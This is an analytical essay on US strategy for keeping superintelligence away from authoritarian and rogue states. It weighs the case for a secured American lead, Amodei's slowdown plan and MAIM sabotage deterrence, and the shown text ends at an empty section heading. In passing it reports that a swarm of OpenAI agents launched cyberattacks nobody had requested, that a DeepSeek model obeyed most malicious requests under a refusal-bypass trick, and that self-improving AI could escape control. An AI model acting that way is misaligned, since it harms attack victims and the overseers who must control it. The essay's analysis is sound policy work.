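# Whether the United States can keep superintelligence from being misused by authoritarian and rogue states

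## What the question asks and the background it needs

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about where artificial intelligence (AI) was heading. He argued that authoritarian governments could use superintelligent AI to conquer the world and control their own people completely, and that rogue states could use it to threaten mass death. His remedy was for the United States to keep its lead in AI, which he thought it could do only if its laboratories stopped leaking secrets.

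Misuse means that people deliberately use a working, obedient AI system for conquest, repression or killing. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people who run it. The two dangers are connected, because a government that fears losing a race has less time to check its own systems. Aschenbrenner thinks a two-year lead would leave time for such checks but a two-month lead would not. Keeping superintelligence from being misused can mean that the United States stops a rival from getting it, deters a rival that has it from using it, or arranges that nobody, including Americans, builds it. Much of the disagreement is over which of these is feasible.

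### Basic terms

Superintelligence is AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Aschenbrenner pictures billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, each much smarter than the best human ones, inventing new technology day and night. Nobody has built superintelligence. By November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. But the AI laboratories' internal models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*.

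A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights (Shen 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). At one byte per weight, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training a frontier model is very expensive but copying it costs almost nothing, which is why so much of the argument is about security and espionage.

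Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods that let a laboratory train a better model with the same chips. Examples include an improved model architecture and a rule for how best to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data. Aschenbrenner claims in *Situational Awareness* that someone could pass on the essential recipe in "a one-hour call". Critics reply that large training runs also depend on unwritten know-how. Aschenbrenner agrees but thinks Chinese engineers already have that know-how, since they train their own large models.

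Compute means the advanced chips that a developer needs to train and run AI, and the computing done on them. The chips are bulky and countable, so governments can try to restrict them, and the United States bars the sale of the best ones to China. Smugglers try to evade the ban. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for a larger American lead, cites a case in which American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

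Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, so that it acquires some of the same abilities. A developer puts many questions to the stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's models without permission. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of American models.

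Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. A closed model runs on the company's servers, where the company can refuse requests, keep a record of them or close a user's account. The publisher of an open-weight model gives up those powers, and users can remove any refusals it trained into the model. Kimi K3 had little to remove. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report by the British and American government testing institutes, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write software exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations.

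The last term, the intelligence explosion, is the very rapid progress that would follow if AI took over the work of improving AI. Each model would help build a better one, which would build its own successor sooner. AI already does some of this work. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), AI models write 80 percent of Anthropic's code, and in the second quarter of 2026 the company's typical engineer produced eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. These figures show that AI is speeding up its own development, but the volume of code is only a loose measure of research progress, so they don't establish whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

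People inside the companies take the possibility seriously. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao compared the coming explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for legal speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. An explosion would change how much a lead matters in the rivalry between states. A few months' head start matters little when progress is steady, but Aschenbrenner argues that during an explosion it could be the difference between roughly human-level systems and substantially superhuman ones.

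### The field in December 2026

American companies build the strongest models. The best known of these companies, called frontier laboratories, are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337, which an earlier Claude had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

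Three months is probably the low end. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, and put it about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI 2026). *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements by the research institute Epoch AI, gives an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. The estimate also depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model, knowingly or not, for questions they have seen.

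*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies and lobbies for export controls, so its figures call for some caution, but this one is consistent with the government's. The American lead is shorter on all of these measures than the two years that Aschenbrenner calls healthy.

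All of them compare models that outsiders can use. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public products, according to the more than two dozen people who spoke to Mills, and many employees doubt that the companies can release them safely. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) reported that researchers at each company, while testing such models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public.

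A government has good reason to want to be first with a model like that. Anthropic argued in May that if a Chinese laboratory had been the first to build a model like Mythos Preview, an earlier model that could find software vulnerabilities and chain them together, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. But unreleased models make the true American lead hard to measure. Chinese laboratories also seem to be keeping their best models to themselves, according to the same paper, so the lag of the best downloadable model is an uncertain guide to what the Chinese state could use.

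### Three routes to a powerful system, and misuse at home

A hostile state could steal a powerful system, copy it or build its own.

A thief who steals the weights needs only chips to run the finished model, while one who steals algorithmic secrets learns how to train a model but must still pay for the training. Aschenbrenner considers the loss of weights more serious, because China could use a stolen "automated AI researcher" to start its own intelligence explosion. RAND, an American research institute, grades laboratories on a five-level scale by how capable an attacker they could stop. Anthropic did not think its existing protection was good enough for its next generation of models, and it delayed the start of training for the next one by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage that StanislavKrym quoted, Amodei explained that the delay was mainly to improve the security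 of the weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend).

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, can copy a model's abilities without anyone stealing its weights. It requires only the access that ordinary customers have, so it works only on models that a laboratory lets customers use. A company that keeps its strongest model for internal use prevents that model from being distilled this way, but gives thieves more reason to steal its weights. Once a company has distilled an American model and published the result as an open-weight model, people who could not have done the distillation themselves can download it.

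Building frontier AI is slow and expensive, and Anthropic considers China the only country besides the United States with well-funded, highly talented laboratories trying to do it. China's weak point is compute. A forecast that Anthropic cites puts the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's output of computing power at 4 percent of its American rival Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Aschenbrenner, writing two years earlier, thought the chips China could already make were good enough, if it made enough of them, and that electricity would become the tighter limit. China has the advantage in electricity, having added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the whole United States has.

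These routes can be combined, and closing one makes the others more valuable. A Chinese company can train a model of its own design on smuggled chips or on American chips in a Southeast Asian data centre. It can legally use the data centre remotely because US export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. It can also improve the model using an American model's answers.

The country that builds superintelligence first could misuse it without having to steal it or catch up with a rival. The people in charge would already have the system, quite possibly by lawful means, and securing a laboratory against foreign spies does not protect against its own management or government. Aschenbrenner writes that anyone who holds superintelligence, Americans included, will feel "the terrible temptation to use this power" to crush opposition, and he places his hope in the constitutional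 order that the American founders designed. Whether that order would hold is a separate question from whether China can catch up, but keeping secrets from foreigners could make misuse at home harder to prevent, because fewer Americans would know what the system is doing.

### Kinds of adversary

"Authoritarian and rogue states" covers governments with very different resources, and the debate usually adds terrorists. The authoritarian great power in most of these arguments is China. It has engineers, spies, chip factories and money, so all three routes are open to it. It also has cities, trade and a ruling party to protect, so threats and bargains could influence it.

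North Korea is the usual example of a small rogue state. It could not train a frontier model, but it might steal one, and it can download any that others publish. The US government assesses that North Korea has a national programme to develop biological weapons but only a "limited ability" to genetically engineer biological products. Aschenbrenner asks what would happen if superintelligence removed that limit. The fear is that even a poor state that could not win a war could blackmail others with a new disease.

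A terrorist group has even fewer means and will mostly depend on what is already public, but the capabilities of public models are no longer negligible. In an October 2026 study by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 per attack. In the tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about well-protected targets but more relevant to small, badly defended organisations.

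A measure that works against one of these adversaries can fail against another. Export controls can limit a great power's training runs but may barely affect a group that runs a downloaded model on rented chips. The threat of retaliation is much less likely to deter people with no territory than a government. Better security for American model weights would hinder both Chinese and North Korean hackers, but open-weight models would remain available to anyone. The value of the American lead also depends on the adversary. An eight-month lead over China might decide a contest if an intelligence explosion were under way. Against a terrorist group that waits for an open-weight model to catch up, the same lead helps only if someone uses the time to build defences.

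Proposals for what to do fall into four groups. Aschenbrenner wants to secure an American lead. A second group would deter any country's bid for sole control by threatening to sabotage it. A third wants an agreement not to build superintelligence; Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, would pause, negotiate a slowdown with China and resume only if the talks failed. The fourth focuses on limiting power inside the United States. The groups disagree on five questions of fact: whether superintelligence would let one state conquer others, whether it would make a dictatorship permanent, whether American laboratories can prevent theft, whether anyone can stop China from copying American models or building its own, and whether rogue states and terrorists can be denied the most dangerous capabilities.

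## The case for an American lead with tightly secured laboratories

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to reach superintelligence well before any hostile government, and then use that lead to decide how everyone else lives with the technology. His argument in *Situational Awareness* can be summarized as six claims.

1. Superintelligence will decide military power. A country that is a couple of years ahead will dominate every country that is behind.
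2. China can compete. It can outbuild the United States in data centres and power stations, and it can steal the algorithms, or the finished model, from American laboratories.
3. Nobody yet knows how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and countries in a tight race will not stop to find out.
4. No treaty would hold during the race, because a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months.
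5. The United States and its allies therefore need a lead of about two years, part of which they can spend on safety.
6. Once it is clear that they will win, they should offer their rivals a deal. They would promise not to interfere in the rivals' affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return the rivals would accept safety rules and nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading to more states or groups.

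Aschenbrenner argues that American laboratories must lock down their secrets. In June 2024 he predicted that they would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, a period that has now ended. He also wants the largest data centres to be in the United States, and he thinks the laboratories have a duty to work with the military and the intelligence agencies.

He writes that he trusts societies that can notice their mistakes and change course. His case doesn't depend on American values being the right ones, and he says he doesn't know what the right values are. He also doesn't claim to know what the Chinese Communist Party would do with superintelligence, but he thinks its record, including its internment of about a million Uyghurs, makes it too big a gamble to count on the party leaving other countries alone.

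### Which premises carry the conclusion

Most of the urgency comes from the first claim. Aschenbrenner thinks a Chinese lead in superintelligence would be more dangerous than one in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, which the United States could make up for elsewhere. He expects superintelligence to speed up every kind of weapons research at once, and he compares the result to the Gulf War, in which a coalition with better technology crushed a very large Iraqi army.

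Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks advocates of a lead assert its military value more than they demonstrate it. He asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in, how large it has to be, and why factories, energy, alliances and logistics would stop mattering. On factories, Aschenbrenner expects AI to automate labour, which would turn a lead in AI into a lead in production, with economic growth of tens of percent a year. But he allows up to a decade for the leader's economy to pull far ahead. A lead of only a year or two would have to matter sooner, through hacking or new weapons, and the argument for that is more speculative.

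The second claim contains two worries that call for different policies. Restricting chip sales and building more power stations at home would help keep China from outbuilding the United States, while tighter security would guard against theft. Aschenbrenner stresses theft because he credits better algorithms with at least half of AI progress. He expected the American advantage in algorithms to be worth as much, within a few years, as a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger. That advantage could keep the United States ahead even if China built as many data centres, but China would catch up if it stole the algorithms.

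The case for tight security depends on American secrets being both valuable and hard to rediscover. If Chinese researchers can find equally good methods on their own, guarding the American ones delays China less. Guarding model weights matters even then, because a thief can use a stolen model without rediscovering how to build it. Aschenbrenner adds that if China stole a model and had fewer scruples about safety, it could go through the intelligence explosion faster than the United States and finish first.

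The third claim determines how long the lead has to be. Aschenbrenner imagines the leader stopping for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to check that its systems are safe, or giving a large share of its compute to alignment research. A six-month stop would leave a country with a two-year lead still 18 months ahead, but it would erase a two-month lead. If today's lead is 6 to 12 months, as Amodei estimates, the stop would use up at least half of it and perhaps all.

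How much of its lead a country can give up also depends on how large a lead it needs to win. If a few months turned out to be enough, a country two years ahead could give up most of its lead and still win. But it would have to know quite precisely how far ahead it was, which is hard when both sides keep their best models to themselves.

The bigger uncertainty is how long it takes to make AI safe. In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far too short for that. If Lifland is right, the fifth claim fails even if the earlier ones are true, because the United States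 could do everything Aschenbrenner recommends and still not have enough time. The fourth claim, that no treaty would hold, then matters much more, because an agreement with China would be the only remaining way to get that time.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In May 2026 Anthropic made its own case for a lead by describing two versions of 2028, the year by which it expects "transformative AI systems" to exist. In the good version, policymakers have tightened the controls on chips and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. When an American laboratory makes a major advance in 2028, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world economy runs on American AI, and the US government uses its advantage to bargain with China over AI governance and trade.

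In the bad scenario, policymakers have failed to close the loopholes or have loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and the Chinese state adopts them faster than American institutions adopt theirs, including for military hacking. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap data centres running second-tier models, mainly to poorer countries, and Beijing gains influence there.

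Anthropic wants the US government to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, including by ending smuggling and Chinese laboratories' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close the data-centre loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill by the time Anthropic published its paper. The company also wants Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal, and wants American laboratories to share information about them with one another and with the government. It also wants the government to promote exports of American AI so that Chinese suppliers don't get established abroad first.

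The target of 12 to 24 months matches Aschenbrenner's two years only at its upper end. Aschenbrenner puts security against spies first, whereas Anthropic puts chip controls first, and none of Anthropic's three requests concerns the theft of weights from American laboratories. Both positions could be right, since a country with few chips has more reason to steal weights, but they would lead a government to focus its effort on different things.

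Anthropic is also less sure that the country with the best model wins. It names three areas of competition besides model quality: how widely a country uses AI at home, whose AI the rest of the world buys, and how well a society holds together while its economy changes. A country with slightly worse models could gain the advantage by using them more. This makes Anthropic's argument less vulnerable to Bauschard's objection than Aschenbrenner's is, but it also weakens the claim that a lead in models is decisive.

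Aschenbrenner expects a moment when it becomes clear that the United States will win. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. If Anthropic is right, the Chinese government may never accept that it has lost. Anthropic supports talking to Chinese experts about safety without waiting for that acceptance, although it shares Aschenbrenner's belief that such talks go best when the United States is far ahead.

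Both also think that a close race would be bad for safety. Anthropic expects the pressure to make companies release models sooner and governments delay regulation. It adds that Chinese laboratories already take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results. In a US government test that Anthropic cites, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures show that it matters who leads, but not that a larger American lead would make American laboratories more careful. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, the lead is still growing, so the United States has not yet used any of it to slow down.

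### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Four months later Amodei did ask for a slowdown. In his September essay, he gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, on targets unrelated to their task. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He had thought calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but he now thinks the extra time would be useful.

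His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, each frontier laboratory would let outside evaluators work inside it, with roughly the access of employees, to check that it kept its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this on its own. Second, frontier laboratories across the democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. They would need their governments' help, since some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems. Third, the democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side could verify what the other was doing.

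Aschenbrenner also wants an alliance of democracies, but he wants it to negotiate after winning the contest, whereas Amodei wants its members to slow down together and approach Beijing while the contest is still open. In his November essay, Amodei praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and said the United States should seek coordination on safety while maintaining export controls.

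One objection is that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports Amodei's reply that the country is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back. Amodei supports three bills on chip controls for this purpose. He wants to lengthen the lead with export controls and give up some of it for safety. Whether that works depends on whether the controls slow China more than the precautions slow the United States. As of December 2026, the plan was too new for anyone to have tested it.

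### Whether the leader would spend its lead on safety

Several competing companies hold the American lead, though Aschenbrenner writes as if one decision-maker did. Amodei, whom StanislavKrym quotes, says these companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stopped for six months would probably fall behind an American rival long before China caught up. The national lead would hardly shrink, but the country wouldn't gain six months for safety, because the rival would have carried on. The companies can use the national lead for safety only if they all slow down together, which is why the second step of Amodei's plan matters.

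RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, used illustrative numbers to explain why a worried company might keep going. Suppose its leaders think things have about an 80 percent chance of going right if they build superintelligence quickly, but only 60 percent if a competitor does. By their estimate, stopping alone would double the chance of disaster, from 20 to 40 percent. This reasoning is sensible for a company that really is more careful than its competitors, but every company can assume that it is the careful one, and if they all do, none of them will slow down.

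The best evidence about what a leading company will do is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei announced on November 30, 2026, that the delay would last at least six weeks, which he called very substantial in a race this close. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects that included alignment, as Rojas reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

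Lifland estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about one-twentieth of its length, but thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. Its staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods, and pretraining will benefit from what they have learned when it starts.

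Lifland gives more weight to a second measure Anthropic is trying out, a 14-day waiting period during which it will not use a new model to help develop the next one. If the company kept this up while AI accelerates its own development, he expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Using his model, Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of office work by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the requirement starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. He stresses that all these numbers are very uncertain. By his estimates, even the legal requirement Amodei wants would produce a shorter delay than the six-month stop Aschenbrenner had in mind.

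The delay may be worth more than two or three days suggests. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its weights better, the next model will be harder to steal, whenever it arrives. Another commenter, Archimedes, wondered whether there was any sacrifice, since a company that had just finished a round of pretraining might have been about to move on to the later stages of training anyway. Jacob Young replied that an employee who knew such a public announcement to be false would probably say so. As things stand, the delay shows that a leading company will voluntarily give up a little time, but it is weak evidence that one would give up half a year with more at stake and a rival close behind.

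### Running the race it warns about

Twelve days before Amodei's announcement, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while it "races to build it first". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Constantin reported in *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) that CAIS supported this conclusion by accusing Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages, of abandoning in February 2026 its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

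More than 1,000 people signed within a week. They include the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for building AI as fast as possible. People with such different views can share a distrust of Anthropic without agreeing on what anyone should do instead. The second charge bears most directly on the case for a lead. If a company promises to stop under certain conditions, outsiders can hold it to that promise. Anthropic could have decided against the November delay without breaking any such promise.

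In his November essay, Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy in general terms. By a "Race to the Top" he means setting an example that competitors feel pressure to follow, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies usually then took more interest in the practice. He admits there is "a real tension", because the method works better for a leading company, and a leading company speeds up the whole field. But he thinks Anthropic's record justifies the approach. He also thinks pausing is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

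Mowshowitz finds the recruiting story believable but not the conclusion. Anthropic's lead pushes its competitors both to imitate its safety practices and to build superintelligence faster. That is a bad trade if, as Mowshowitz believes, even Anthropic's practices are far from good enough. Amodei concedes that a company in second place can also set an example, though a less powerful one, so setting an example does not by itself justify being first. The argument about authoritarian states is a stronger reason to be first, but it justifies staying ahead of China, which OpenAI or Google could also do. The case for Anthropic in particular again depends on its being more careful than they are.

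### What the advocates stand to gain

Aschenbrenner runs an AI investment fund, so he may profit if governments and companies spend on AI as heavily as he recommends. Anthropic's three requests would hamper its competitors. Chip controls limit what Chinese companies can train and how many customers they can serve. A ban on distillation would protect Anthropic's models from cheaper imitations, and government help with exports would bring it customers. The company has a lot of money at stake. Its shares began trading on November 19, 2026, in the largest public offering ever, which raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*, the CAIS newsletter.

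The call for a slowdown is also open to suspicion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was already winning when Amodei proposed it, and questions whether the industry should police itself at all. A rule that slows everyone down could help whoever is in front when it takes effect. But some of what Amodei asks for would work against Anthropic's interests. He wants the government to be able to block the company's training runs, and he opposes any weakening of its liability for the harm it causes.

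The advocates may still be right, though their claims deserve more trust where others have checked them. US government tests support the claim that Chinese models are some months behind. But nobody outside the companies can yet confirm how much of its lead a laboratory would give up.

### The deal with rivals

A lead is temporary, because other states will sooner or later build or steal superintelligence of their own. The plan in *Situational Awareness* therefore ends with a bargain, which Aschenbrenner expects China to accept because it will know that it can't win. His precedent is the nuclear arrangement in which the United States helped other countries with peaceful nuclear technology and they agreed in return to rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, backed by American military power.

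The precedent fits only in part. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945, but it did not persuade the Soviet Union to do without them, and the Soviets tested one in 1949. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, five countries had tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty let all five keep them. The nuclear bargain was mainly between countries that had the bomb and countries that didn't. Aschenbrenner's deal would ask the leader's main rival to accept a permanently weaker position, which is much more than the Soviet Union ever agreed to.

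China would also have to believe that it has lost and that the United States would keep its word. The tighter the security at American laboratories, the less the Chinese government will know about what they have built, so the United States would need to reveal enough of its strength to be convincing without revealing how it achieved it. And if superintelligence gives its owner complete dominance, as the first claim holds, China would have no way to enforce a promise of noninterference.

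Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Aschenbrenner expects all sides to be strongly tempted to disable an enemy's data centres before the enemy can use its AI to build missile defences or drone swarms. His proposed deal is meant partly to prevent a last-ditch military attempt to sabotage the Western effort. But he would offer it only once the outcome is clear, and a government that sees defeat coming has reason to attack before then.

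## The case for deterring any country from monopolising superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases a policy on the same fear of an early attack. It argues that the United States and China would each sabotage any project that seemed about to give the other sole control of superintelligence. The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because neither would survive.

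"Superintelligence Strategy", published in March 2025, is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. It proposes deterrence as the answer to great-power rivalry. It also recommends keeping chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and making more chips and drones at home.

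### Why a rival's success and its failure are both threats

If the United States began a crash programme to build superintelligence, China would have reason to stop it before it succeeded. If the Americans kept control of the superintelligence, they might be able to neutralise China's nuclear weapons and dictate terms. If they lost control of it, it could kill everyone, including people in China. American promises not to misuse superintelligence would address only the first danger.

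*Superintelligence Strategy* warns most strongly about an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully automated AI research that could set off an intelligence explosion. It gives the example of a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. The paper argues that a developer that tried this at full speed with existing safeguards would very probably lose control, which would make the fastest route to a monopoly also the most likely to end in disaster.

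Supporters of deterrence point out that governments have contemplated preventive attacks before. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but never did. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cases of actual sabotage: Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear project, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But none of these countries could have retaliated with a nuclear arsenal like the ones China and the United States have today.

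### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses in order of severity:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read a developer's internal messages and break into its scientists' phones.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders steal the weights, corrupt the training data or make chips fail more often. Training is unpredictable at the best of times, so the developer may not realise why its model turned out badly.
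3. **Open cyberattack.** The attacker deletes code or disables a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. **Physical attack.** Missiles or saboteurs hit data centres or the power plants that supply them. The authors think this is probably unnecessary.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The attacker hits many data centres or threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

If both sides know the escalation ladder in advance, a government is less likely to mistake a cyberattack for the start of a general war. The paper also proposes that countries deliberately keep their AI projects vulnerable. The model is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's missiles. Countries would put data centres far from cities and let rivals inspect them, perhaps using AI inspectors that report only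 whether a site is breaking the rules.

The authors deny that they are calling for attacks. They say MAIM "already describes" the superpowers' position, because frontier training depends on huge, visible data centres that nobody can yet defend against hypersonic missiles. Governments would not need a treaty; they would only need to know that their projects are exposed. Hendrycks and Schmidt made a weaker claim in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, writing that they "expect it will become the default regime".

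The weaker claim is easier to defend. Deterrence requires buildings that are exposed to attack, governments willing to attack them, and rivals who believe those governments would. In early 2026 the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr judged in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither Washington nor Beijing yet seemed to see the competition this way.

### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

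Nuclear deterrence works by retaliation. A country that strikes first expects the enemy's surviving missiles to destroy it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, expresses this as a threshold. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if it doesn't, and I the cost of mounting the strike. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

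(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If π is 0.1, D is 100 and I is 10, the prize has to exceed 1,000, ten times the damage from retaliation. As π approaches zero, no prize is large enough.

The paper argues that threatening to punish the winner of an AI race afterwards would not work as a deterrent. Whoever first builds and controls an AI as capable as people across the board will dominate the country in second place, which can then no longer hit back.

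MAIM avoids this problem because the attack comes before the project is finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from getting a nuclear bomb. The attacker doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike. It can even stay anonymous, since the prospect of sabotage discourages a developer no matter who carries it out.

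But early action requires knowledge that nuclear deterrence doesn't. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the victim of a nuclear launch can see the missiles coming, knows who sent them and can be almost certain that some of its own will get through in reply. AI progress, by contrast, is gradual and partly hidden, and nobody knows how well sabotage would work.

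The two systems also differ in calm periods, because nuclear deterrence holds as long as each side waits, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to attack first. Mazarr says this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace rested on the futility of a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja object to judging MAIM by nuclear standards, and they are right that it is a different mechanism. But that difference also means that the long nuclear peace is little evidence that MAIM would be stable.

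### When sabotage pays

A government that is thinking of sabotaging a rival's project should go ahead only if

chance of detection × chance of success × loss avoided > cost

Detection here means that the government correctly identifies a dangerous project in time to stop it. The losses from attacking include any retaliation by the rival, and the attacker suffers them even if its intelligence was wrong.

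Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of detection is 0.5, the chance of success is 0.4 and the loss avoided is 100. The expected benefit of sabotage is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20. If its drawbacks amount to 15, sabotage is worthwhile. If the chance of detection is 0.3, the benefit falls to 12 and the threat of sabotage fails, because a rival that knows these numbers won't believe it. Even if the chance of detection stayed at 0.5, the rival could make the threat fail by protecting its data centres until the chance of success fell below 0.3, or by threatening retaliation that raised the drawbacks above 20.

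Sabotage can also fail to deter even when it is worth attempting. In the first example, it stops the project only one time in five, and a government that hopes to dominate the world might accept an 80 percent chance that its project survives. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary, add that a country loses its AI programme whether it gives it up or a rival wrecks it, so it may as well continue and hope the programme survives.

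Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the pressure would continue after the first attack. The attacks would grow more severe, the target would have to divert money from research to protection, and its refusal to back down would reveal its intentions. This answer relies on the upper rungs of the ladder. *Refining MAIM* (2025), which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), distinguishes deterrence by denial, a threat to make a project fail, from deterrence by punishment, a threat to make a country suffer even if its project succeeds. Abecassis thinks sabotage would only delay a determined rival, which pushes the attacker towards punishment and a greater risk of war.

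### Seeing a rival's progress

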